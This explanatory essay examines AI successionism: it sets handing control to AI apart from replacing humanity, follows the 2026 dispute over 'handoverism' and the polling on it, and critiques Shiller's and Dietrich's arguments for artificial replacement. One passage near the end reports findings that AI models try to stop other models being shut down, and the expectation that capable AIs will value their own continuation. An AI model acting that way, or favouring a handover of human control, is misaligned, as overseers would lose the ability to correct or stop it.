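# Arguments that AI should succeed humanity, and how to judge whether they are motivated

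## What it means to want AI to succeed humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place. A few philosophers, AI researchers and technology entrepreneurs hold it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named it, though the idea is decades older. After spending an evening with its supporters, the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that they think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct as a result.

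That description contains two separate claims, that AIs should be in charge and that a world without humans would be fine. Many people who would let AIs run the world are horrified at the thought of a world without people.

### Handover and replacement

In a handover, humans still exist but AIs make the decisions that steer the world. In a replacement, only AIs remain, whether humans died out gradually or something killed them. Some critics call these "control successionism" and "experiential successionism". The word "experiential" refers to the value claim behind replacement, that a universe in which only AIs experience anything could still be good, and perhaps better than ours.

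Handover and replacement could each happen without the other. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Elon Musk has said for more than a decade that humans will be "like pet Labradors" after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In that future, humans would be alive and well fed but wouldn't run anything. Replacement without handover is stranger but possible. Humans could keep control of every government and company, choose in each generation to have fewer children, and decide to leave the planet to the AIs.

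Handover also comes in degrees. Someone who rides to work in a self-driving car has given up a decision, and nobody thinks this ends human self-government. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, complains that people talk loosely about this, since AIs will of course get some decision-making power and anyone who lets an AI write code has already given it some. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, makes a proposal at the far end of the range, which *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes. Humans would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that its goals match what they want), and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay, lists five visions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo thinks, with some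 hesitation, that Alexander prefers the last of these.

A useful test is whether people could take back the decisions they have handed to AI. A city can order its driverless cars off the road, but it is hard to see how anyone could remove the AI in Alexander's proposal if they came to regret putting it in charge.

### Chosen or forced, wanted or merely expected

Alexander's handover is voluntary in that humans decide on it. But Teslo reasonably asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, because a succession that one laboratory chooses on behalf of eight billion people is voluntary only for the laboratory. A biologist Samuel met wanted humans to merge with AI and then let the AI direct both its own evolution and theirs. He added that only a select group of people would make it through.

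How AI replaces humanity matters as well as the end result. In one scenario, people come to prefer AI companions to children, birth rates fall for three centuries, and the last human dies peacefully of old age. In another, AIs kill everybody in a week. Both end with AIs and no humans, but an author who has defended that outcome has not defended either way of reaching it.

People who want AI to succeed humanity differ on which AI would qualify. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the symposium that Samuel attended, wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that it should steer the future instead of humans. His claim is conditional on the AI being good enough. Someone could accept it, conclude that the AIs now being developed won't be worthy successors, and campaign to shut the AI companies down. A researcher from one of those companies, who sat beside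 Samuel over drinks, had a much lower standard. He told her it's okay if humans don't survive, since AIs have trained on human text and in some sense the human spirit will live on. Almost any descendant of today's chatbots would meet that standard, including a vicious one. Evidence that real AI systems lie or cheat is therefore a serious problem for the researcher's position but hardly affects Faggella's conditional claim.

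People also confuse what they expect with what they want. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said its members "share the intuition that it is inevitable" without agreeing that it is good. Someone at a large AI lab likewise told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other.

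Showing only that humans can't stop AI from taking over gives them no reason to welcome it, just as the inevitability of death is no reason to like death. Still, it is easy to slide from thinking something is inevitable to thinking it is good. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects new ideologies to present AI replacing humans as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable".

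### Terms the arguments use

A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient because kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas denting a car wrongs at most the car's owner. Whether any AI is or could become a moral patient is an open question. It matters because if the AIs that outlasted humanity had no experiences or interests, then however intelligent they were, nothing would ever again go well or badly for anyone.

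*Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Suppose a world of 8 billion humans with 5 units of well-being each, for a total of 40 billion, and a world of 20 billion AIs with 5 units each, for a total of 100 billion. A total utilitarian would prefer the AI world to the human one, but would prefer a world with both populations, which totals 140 billion, to either. So a total utilitarian who favours getting rid of humans must also assume that there isn't room for everybody, because humans use land and energy that would produce more well-being if AIs used them.

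On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people who exist or will exist anyway. The 20 billion AIs will exist only if somebody builds them, so their happiness is no reason to build them, and killing 8 billion people to make room for them is simply a loss. But if humans die out because they stop having children, the grandchildren who are never born are not people who would have existed anyway. The outcome could be worse only for people already alive who mind, such as those who wanted grandchildren. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore condemn the massacre in the example above but has few grounds for objecting to the three centuries of falling birth rates.

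*Speciesism* means giving a being's interests more or less weight solely because of its species. For example, a person is speciesist if they know that a human and a chatbot can suffer equally but still count the human's suffering for more just because it is human. Saving the human first is not speciesist if the reason is that the human can suffer and the chatbot can't.

An *unaligned AI* is an AI whose goals do not match human preferences. It need not be hostile or a moral patient. Most AI companies try to align their systems with human values. The successionists whom Samuel describes think this is a mistake, because they expect AIs to become humanity's moral superiors. That expectation needs its own support, since an AI that does not share human preferences might have better ones or might want something worthless.

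### Who has held the view

The main landmarks before 2026 are these:

- In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*, in which he presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs.
- In 2007 the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued in *After the Humans Are Gone* that people should build machines morally better than themselves and then leave the world to them.
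- In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of speciesism. As Vox tells it, Page thought that humans should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed.
- In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller published *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which rests on the thought that artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans.
- In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".
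- From 2023 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), spoke publicly in favour of succession as a next step in the development of the universe.
- In September 2025 Faggella held his invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

Not everyone who attended the symposium agreed that AI should succeed humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to say that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, an organiser, joked that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The joke also reflects Faggella's own estimate of how rare their view is.

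Musk's position seems to have changed. On 5 October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the operating system, after which it has nothing more to do.) The post had 5.6 million views when Torres (2026) reproduced it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready "to replace humans with machines", and Ball took it to mean that humanity is building a successor species. Teslo thinks Musk has accepted the possibility that he went into AI to fight.

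They may be right, but the post is ambiguous. It defines success for humanity without specifying whether any humans would still be around to enjoy it. Read alongside the remark about Labradors, it could just as well describe a handover to AI.

### Torres's objection to the word

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out most of the people it should cover. For Torres, AI successionists want autonomous AIs, built from scratch, to displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island". A much larger group in Silicon Valley rejects this and wants *posthumans*, beings who start out as people and then merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" because either future would, in Torres's view, end the biological species.

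Torres divides the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. Some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view, in contrast to the replacement view. Torres doesn't think coexistence could last, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would go on consuming resources, so the posthumans would have little reason to keep them around.

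This seems right as a point about vocabulary. Samuel's reporting supports it, since some guests at Faggella's symposium did not call themselves AI successionists and hoped to keep a heavily modified humanity going. The point also raises a hard case for the definition of replacement. If every human uploads and the last body dies, whether humans still exist depends on whether an upload is still a human being, or even the same person, and philosophers disagree about that.

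Torres has weaker support for the further claim that people like Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, belong to a pro-extinctionist movement. Torres's evidence is that Altman talks of merging with machines and has signed up to have his brain digitised, and that Amodei has written hopefully about longer lives, modified biology and uploads. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out, but infers that posthumans would let ordinary humans disappear, so anyone who wants posthumans is in effect working for extinction. Even if that forecast is correct, Amodei may not believe it. He would then be mistaken about the consequences of what he hopes for, which is different from wanting humanity gone. Torres's argument also assumes that posthumans would care about usefulness and little else, but beings who began as people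 might well care about other people.

### The quarrel over "handoverism"

In November 2026 the argument shifted from replacement to handover, and people began using the word "handoverism", though they define it slightly differently. Parekh defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines it as the belief that humanity *should* hand over control to some all-powerful AI. Only Parekh's definition includes the resigned people in Ball's silent consensus.

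As Mills reports it, the case for handover begins with the claim that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational and perhaps unethical. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Teslo has two main replies. The first is that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent enough to trust with everything. The second is that even if someone did, people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, which makes it hard to say what democracy would still mean. The car analogy doesn't answer the second reply, because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go.

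Much of the dispute has been about who believes what. Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. His sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also mentioned an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a handover of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often spoken in favor of human control of AI and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then rejected handover himself.

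Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial, and infers his support from his writings and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest thing to a counterexample he could find was the slide, which he dates to 2023, and he doubts that the company fully approved it. The quotations that Mills collected fit Mowshowitz's reading better. Amodei has said that "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions should go to AI, and he has sketched an economy in which AIs might distribute resources, but he has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. This would delegate a lot to AI, but much less than asking an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

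On 18 November Ball published his Harvard lecture on OpenAI's website, in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), with a note that the views were his own. By early December it was hard to find an executive who would defend handover. Mowshowitz, unimpressed, argues that the AI companies know people don't want it and have nothing better to offer. He discusses one serious alternative, from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use AI monitoring and well-aligned AIs to keep dangerous systems in check. This would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that every plan except not building superintelligence is either handover or at least as bad. If he's right, many so-called handoverists take superintelligence as given and see a benevolent ruler as the least bad result, rather than preferring handover to human control.

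### How many people agree

The polls measure attitudes to handover and provide little direct evidence about replacement. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

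These are clear majorities, but they fall short of Torres's claim that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people are against an AI takeover. In the Blue Rose poll, about four in ten respondents did not reject a world run by superintelligent AI, including anyone who was unsure.

There are only guesses about how many people who work on AI hold these views. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the share is higher inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks and based the estimate on conversations, so it isn't very reliable. Teslo's impression is that few people support replacement, though Teslo has overheard some who would accept the disappearance of all humans if something better came next.

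*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It used language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had argued for. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overblown, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI is impossible to control, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But podcast guests are not a random sample, and someone who privately welcomed extinction might not say so to a large audience. Across the whole podcast, speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. The premise that extinction would be bad, which defenders of replacement deny, is the sort that people don't bother to state.

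## The argument that artificial beings would live better and behave better

A few philosophers have argued that human extinction would not be bad if the right machines outlasted us. Derek Shiller argues that artificial beings could live better lives than humans do, and Eric Dietrich argues that they would do less harm. These are different claims, because a machine could be happy and still harm others, or the reverse.

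### Shiller's four premises

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, defends what he calls the Artificial Replacement Thesis. His argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of natural minds, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build these minds without the vices and bodily defects of human beings.
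3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and the effort, land, energy and raw materials that keep humans alive would do more good if artificial beings had them.

He concludes that once such beings are possible, people should engineer human extinction and use the resources to create and sustain humanity's replacements.

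Shiller takes the premise about minds for granted, though a footnote gives a quick argument for it. If interactions between neurons control everything people do, and artificial parts can do a neuron's job, then connecting those parts correctly will produce a creature that acts as humans do. He admits that it is debatable whether the creature would also feel anything.

Shiller bases his premise about vices on evolution, which favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So people age, want things they can't have, give in to temptations they later regret, and treat outsiders cruelly. He infers that an intelligent being could lack all these faults. That seems right, but it doesn't show that engineers could easily build such a being.

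### From climate change to artificial children

Shiller argues mainly for the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a duty that nearly everyone accepts, not to improve our own lives in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us. He calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, and it explains why it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for economic gain.

Even this duty faces a puzzle, the *non-identity problem*. Who comes to exist depends on when people conceive, and a large change in energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Suppose that a country burns all its coal, and that a woman born there in 2200 has a hard life that is still worth living. If the country had left the coal in the ground, her parents would never have met. Burning it did not make her worse off, because she would not otherwise have existed. The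 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same reasoning to climate action and finds that such action probably makes no particular future person better off. This is awkward for anyone with a person-affecting view, which holds, in Derek Parfit's wording as given in the encyclopedia, that the "bad" act must be "bad for" someone. Burning the coal seems to have been bad for nobody.

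Shiller assumes that burning the coal is wrong without trying to solve this problem. It follows that people can't excuse making the future worse by pointing out that they also changed who would live in it. Nor can they dismiss a chance to make the future better on the ground that different beings would enjoy it. Anyone who accepts a duty not to harm the future but rejects a duty to improve it has to find some other difference between the two duties.

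One candidate is the distinction between doing and allowing. A generation that burns the coal produces a bad future, while a generation that declines to build happier successors only allows the future to be less good than it could have been. Shiller finds this distinction "highly suspect". He thinks it gets its appeal from the distinction between intending a bad result and only foreseeing it, which doesn't help here because neither of his principles depends on anyone's intentions.

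The non-identity problem undermines the reply that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. Different choices create different groups of people at different levels of well-being, so no particular future person's well-being goes up or down. A ban on lowering well-being can then only be a ban on choosing the lower level, which amounts to a requirement to choose the higher one. In a footnote, Shiller considers whether the future might have a default course, so that people must not make it worse than that course but need not make it better. He doubts that it has one, because the shape of the future depends so heavily on what people choose.

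He gives up on defaults too quickly. Humans have always had human children, so continuing to have them is a very clear default. Someone who thinks defaults matter will see engineered extinction as the departure that needs a justification.

Shiller's last argument is that almost every large policy will do some good and some harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, people could hardly do anything, so the good must count too. This shows that benefits can make up for harms, but not that people have a duty to create those benefits. Parents may have a child knowing that it will sometimes suffer, because they expect the good in its life to outweigh the suffering. It doesn't follow that couples who don't want children are neglecting a duty.

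Many people think there is a strong reason not to create someone who will be miserable but no strong reason to create someone who will be happy. Jonathan Bennett, whom Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) cites, explains the first half by saying that an actual person would suffer the misery. Nobody suffers from the absence of a happy child. Ben Bradley, whom Shiller also cites, replies that this asymmetry conflicts with the plausible rule of rational choice that adding an irrelevant third option shouldn't change how someone ranks the other two. The dispute is far from settled, so for now a person can condemn the burning of the coal without accepting a duty to create happier successors.

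### Choosing the best child

Shiller's second argument relies on *procreative beneficence*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that couples should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had embryo selection in mind, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that supporters of screening embryos for many genes at once still appeal to his principle. Shiller extends it to machines, arguing that if artificial children would have better lives than biological ones, parents should choose artificial children, and that it makes no moral difference that they are made of silicon and that nobody gave birth to them.

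The non-identity problem arises here too, since a couple who pick one embryo do not benefit the other. Savulescu and his co-author Guy Kahane answer that the choice can make the outcome better without making it better for the child, as *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children under the best possible conditions?* explains. They think that people who could put either a "bundle of joy" or a "bundle of suffering" on the planet plainly ought to choose the joy. Shiller nevertheless prefers his own principle, because procreative beneficence concerns one child at a time and he wants to count every later generation. If people could found a permanent utopia, the benefits would keep accumulating.

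Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu confuses having a reason with having an obligation. Parents have some reason to want the best for their children, but nobody thinks they do wrong by failing to teach them English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, or by having a baby before their circumstances are ideal. This objection has little force against Shiller, who doesn't claim that replacement is obligatory.

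Sparrow's other complaint, that nobody has a satisfactory account of what the best life is, is harder for Shiller to answer. If the best life is the most pleasant one, parents should want children whose brain chemistry keeps them in permanent ecstasy. If it is the one that satisfies the most desires, they should want children who are easily pleased and have no ambition or curiosity. These possibilities are remote for human embryos, but the engineers in Shiller's proposal can set desires and moods however they like. Shiller plainly hopes for something richer, since he imagines artificial beings who fall in love, write novels and appreciate mathematics. He would have to argue that such lives are better than mindless bliss, which might take fewer resources to produce.

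Choosing an embryo also differs from choosing a successor species, because a couple choosing between embryos wants a human child and gets one either way.

### What Shiller does not propose

Shiller's plan is gentler than the phrase "engineer our extinction" suggests. He rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end by generational replacement, or would dwindle away as each generation had fewer children than the one before. His principle covers only benefits that require comparatively little sacrifice from the present generation, so this would have to happen in relative comfort. He sees no reason why the last humans should be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company.

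He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He leaves open whether we have any moral obligation to do so. He does not say that people who keep having children do wrong, since a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle them to choose natural children.

But individual couples decide how many children to have, and if one in ten ignored Shiller's advice and had large families, humanity would carry on. The condition about how much people would lose may also be harder to meet than he supposes. He thinks no weighty justification exists for wanting humans always to be around, but if billions of people would grieve at the end of their species, their grief is a loss, whether or not anyone can justify it.

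In a footnote, Shiller describes a stronger thesis, which he considers about as plausible as his main one, that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give the resources to artificial creatures. He thinks wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives, and that beings with optimal lives would be an improvement.

### Three objections and his replies

Shiller first considers the objection that imperfection is good for us, because a life in which people got whatever they wanted might be happy but meaningless, and an achievement is worth more if the person could have failed. He grants much of this but denies that humans have just the right amount of misery. He observes that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that later solvency will mean more to them. If some imperfections improve a life, engineers could include them by building beings who die, who gamble,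 or who look for love and usually fail because of their own neuroses.

The reply works up to a point, since a machine that someone else designed to be mortal still faces a real limit. But it raises a problem of responsibility, because someone would have to choose to make the machine prone to addiction, which no one did for humans, and could hardly justify that choice as being for the machine's own good.

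Another objection is that medicine and genetics could perfect humans, which would make replacement unnecessary. Shiller expects that building good lives from scratch will be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair. Genes affect character through complicated interactions with the environment, and psychology is far from curing human emotional troubles. He adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. But people who uploaded their minds to computers, as many in Silicon Valley hope to, would not need farmland. If uploads count as human, humanity might become as efficient as its proposed replacements.

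One objection is that humans should be preserved for the sake of diversity, just as gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales are worth preserving even if their lives are less valuable than ours. Shiller replies that artificial beings could vary far more than humans, who mostly share the same bodies, goals and interests. He adds that humans have been terrible for natural diversity, and that an efficient artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings who will be worse off just to add variety. Finally, he would allow a token number of humans to live on in small communities, which means the proposal is no longer extinction and anyone who cares chiefly about the survival of the species could accept it.

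### Reading the argument backwards

Shiller says that readers may take his paper as a *reductio* of its assumptions: if the argument is valid and its conclusion is unacceptable, at least one premise is false. He suggests three places to look for a false premise.

A sceptic may deny that people can create artificial minds, or that anyone could ever know they had succeeded. Shiller calls this position very reasonable but precarious, because it does not answer the moral question and a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. A sceptic may instead hold that humans have some irreplaceable value. Shiller has trouble thinking what it could be, apart from naturalness, and regards the appeal to naturalness as ad hoc. A third objection is that people owe little to future generations, which Shiller describes as an extreme view with few adherents. He adds that readers should set aside their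 bias towards their own species.

This list leaves out the view that people have a strong duty to future generations not to ruin the world they will live in, but no duty to fill that world with the happiest possible beings. That view isn't extreme, and many people probably hold it without having a name for it.

Shiller also treats it as settled that an earlier end to humanity is no worse in itself than a later one, citing James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002). Lenman's position is more qualified, according to the abstract that accompanies the references to *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He thinks an impersonal, timeless perspective gives people few good reasons to care when humanity goes extinct, but that they can appeal to more local and particular concerns once they abandon that perspective. Shiller would need a further argument that they shouldn't abandon it.

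### An example with numbers

Suppose that Earth supplies 100 billion units of resources. They can support either 10 billion humans or 50 billion artificial beings, with the following invented figures:

| | Humans | Artificial beings |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Resource units each | 10 | 2 |
| Welfare each | 50 | 80 |
| Total welfare | 500 billion | 4,000 billion |
| Average welfare | 50 | 80 |

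A total utilitarian prefers the artificial population because it has eight times as much welfare. Most of that advantage comes from artificial beings each using a fifth of the resources, which makes them five times as numerous. Their better lives multiply the total by only 1.6. If their lives were no better than human lives, they would still have five times the total welfare. But if they each needed 20 units of resources, there would be 5 billion of them with a total welfare of 400 billion, and the total utilitarian would keep the humans even with the artificial beings' better lives. So someone who argues for replacement on these grounds needs an estimate of the resources artificial minds will use, as well as a theory of how happy they could be.

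The total view can even favour worse lives if there are enough of them. If each artificial being had a welfare of 11, their total would be 550 billion, still more than the human total. In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) compares a billion deeply fulfilled humans with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living, and utilitarianism seems to require choosing the AIs. This is an AI form of Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that a big enough population of barely tolerable lives would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Shiller's thesis doesn't commit him to favouring worse lives, because it applies only when artificial lives are significantly better than human ones.

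On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. The artificial population also does better on this measure, by 80 to 50, however many resources each being needs. This view doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has an ugly implication of its own. Suppose that resources doubled, so that both populations could live side by side. Total welfare would rise to 4,500 billion, so a total utilitarian would prefer to include the humans. But average welfare would be 75, lower than the 80 that the artificial beings would have alone, so someone who cares only about averages would prefer a world without humans even though there was room for everyone.

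On the person-affecting view, it is wrong to kill 10 billion living humans to free their resources. If the two populations are instead possible next generations, neither is better, except to the extent that people already alive care which one comes. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* reports that the philosopher Jan Narveson held a view of this kind. He compared a small, hardy population with a world of bustling cities and judged the two worlds equally desirable if their inhabitants were similarly happy. On his view, the extra 40 billion beings would add no value in themselves.

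A defender of humanity who relies on this view must also accept, by the same reasoning, that the woman born in 2200 has no complaint about the coal. Shiller's argument relies on most people finding that unacceptable.

His concession about small communities lowers total welfare very little. Suppose that 100 million humans stay and use 1 billion units. The other 99 billion units support 49.5 billion artificial beings, and total welfare comes to 3,965 billion, less than 1% below the maximum. Since removing the last humans would add so little, a small chance of being wrong about the value of artificial lives would give even a committed total utilitarian enough reason to let them stay.

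Hendrycks rejects this way of making the comparison. He proposes that an agent should multiply each being's well-being by that being's connectedness to the agent, then add up the results. Connectedness is roughly how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, values and relationships the being carries. In the example, the human world has the higher total if each artificial being counts for less than an eighth as much as a human. Hendrycks also divides the credit for shared information among everyone who has it, so making trillions of near-identical AIs would add very little. A total utilitarian will say that these weights are just favouritism, and we can't settle that disagreement by calculation.

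### Dietrich's argument from harm

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Dietrich begins with the harm people do to other species. He cites biologists who think up to 20% of living species could become extinct within 30 years, and E. O. Wilson's estimate that half could disappear within a century if the destruction continued at its current rate. He concludes, "So, humans are asteroids." He then adds the harm ordinary people do to one another, from lying and discrimination to rape and murder.

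In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich blames this behaviour on evolved preferences for our kin, our group and mating. On kin, he cites the finding that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed. He compares this with langur monkeys, among whom a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered. Dietrich infers that humans are "morally bounded", meaning that they can improve, but only up to a limit that is much too low.

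He doesn't think this alone would justify extinction, because humans also produce art and science. He thinks these achievements used to be reason enough to keep humanity, but if machines could continue the art and science without the cruelty, humans would still do damage while contributing nothing the machines couldn't. He also thinks there is a duty to build such machines, because everyone is obliged to become more moral, though not to get better at mathematics. If humans have reached their moral limit, they should create beings who can go further.

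The evidence for the limit is weak. Having a stepfather can be the best predictor of abuse even if the great majority of stepfathers never hurt a child. Dietrich's claim that rape is an adaptation, or a by-product of adaptations for mating, is heavily disputed. Even a vice with evolutionary roots can vary greatly in how common it is, as murder rates do between countries whose people have the same evolutionary past. Dietrich himself says that whole societies that openly embraced slavery came to see it as wrong, though he adds that people still practise it widely.

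### Does doing harm justify ending the wrongdoer's kind?

Extinction would be absurd as a punishment, because it would fall on children for harm that other people did. Most of Dietrich's examples concern males, including the langurs, the stepfathers and the young men who commit most rapes. If the harm done by members of a group were enough reason to end the group, his evidence would support phasing out men as soon as women could reproduce without them. Few people would accept that, however much it reduced crime.

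Dietrich could reply that he wants to prevent harm, not to punish anybody. But then he has to show that no milder remedy would work. He expects his machines to be wiser and kinder than humans, and so morally superior that they wouldn't kill us. Such machines could protect forests and children from people without people having to disappear. This would still be a handover, with all the problems that brings, but it would prevent much of the harm he describes. He tells those who hope to improve humans by education, "Great! Give it a try", but doesn't consider that the machines could do the teaching.

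Dietrich's concern for other species also fits badly with Shiller's footnote. Dietrich wants machines that will let the rest of life live in peace, and he counts each lost species against humanity. But if Shiller is right that wild animals mostly have bad lives, leaving nature alone might not reduce suffering, and the two philosophers would want their machines to treat wild habitats such as the rainforest in opposite ways.

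Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a firmer position in *Human Extinction and AI*. They acknowledge that some scholars see extinction as a way to reduce the evil and suffering that humans cause, but contend that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational entities. If that value is absolute, no amount of wrongdoing cancels it. But Dietrich's machines would also be sentient, conscious and rational. The argument therefore supports keeping humans, which may be enough for peaceful coexistence, but it doesn't show that humans matter more than the machines.

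### Would the machines make art?

Dietrich's case depends on the machines preserving what is good about humans, and he considers the objection that they wouldn't. He calls it "Weinberg's Problem", after the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. The machines' makers would give them a purely scientific outlook to keep them from dividing the world into tribes and faiths. Having never thought of thunder as a god's hammer, the machines might feel no awe at anything, and so produce no art or profound science, only better and better versions of themselves.

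Dietrich answers that philosophical puzzles would eventually make the machines wonder, because the puzzles resist every attempt at a solution. The machines would be conscious and unable to explain why, and they would see the world both from their own point of view and from no point of view. They would know that Plato and Aristotle are still worth consulting on such questions, even though Aristotle is no longer worth consulting on physics. This plausibly explains how a machine could come to feel awe. Dietrich gives less reason to think it would write music, and he concedes that humans might not care much for the machines' art.

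### Machines that learn from people

Dietrich planned to discover the algorithms that govern the human mind and then remove at least some of the parts responsible for bad behaviour. Developers instead train today's large language models on enormous quantities of human writing, which contains generosity and patience but also lies, threats, propaganda and contempt for outsiders. A machine with no evolutionary ancestors could learn these from that writing, just as a child learns English without having a gene for it.

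Some of what Dietrich hoped to leave behind may already have appeared in AI models. Hendrycks reports findings by Potter and colleagues (2026) that AI models favour systems resembling themselves and try to stop anyone from shutting down other models. This looks a little like a preference for one's own group, though that isn't the same as hatred of other groups, and the finding doesn't establish that the models learned it from human text. Hendrycks expects capable AIs to care about their own continuation because a system indifferent to it would be worse at pursuing almost any lasting goal. If he is right, removing every trace of human influence from capable AIs wouldn't remove their self-interest.

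That would be as much of a problem for Shiller, who assumes that vices are easy to leave out, as for Dietrich. But neither argument requires the machines to be perfect. Dietrich says that his would be "not perfect angels". Developers also train models further after they have learned from human text, partly to make them honest and considerate. Dietrich's argument requires only that machines with as much power and as little supervision as people have would behave much better than people do, but nobody has yet tested whether they would.

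Dietrich's account of how machines would become kind also has a gap. He thinks moral growth consists in a "Copernican turn", the realisation that others are genuine beings like oneself and therefore matter too. Once engineers have built moral machines, he says, the machines will complete this turn instantly and know that slavery is wrong the minute they consider it. He admits that intelligence alone won't produce concern for others, since plenty of intelligent people are evil, and says that sympathy is part of the turn. But he also says that a machine would acquire sympathy through the turn, so an engineer who followed his account would have to give the machine sympathy before it could make the turn that is supposed to produce it.

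### The comparison with antinatalism

David Benatar, whom Shiller cites on how hard human life is, also thinks it would be better if humans stopped having children and died out. He is an *antinatalist*, and argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that it is always wrong to have children.

Benatar's argument is a bad basis for replacing humanity. If coming into existence always harms whoever comes to exist, including artificial minds that can suffer, then building 50 billion such minds would seriously harm all 50 billion. In the resource example, his reasoning favours leaving all 100 billion units unused.

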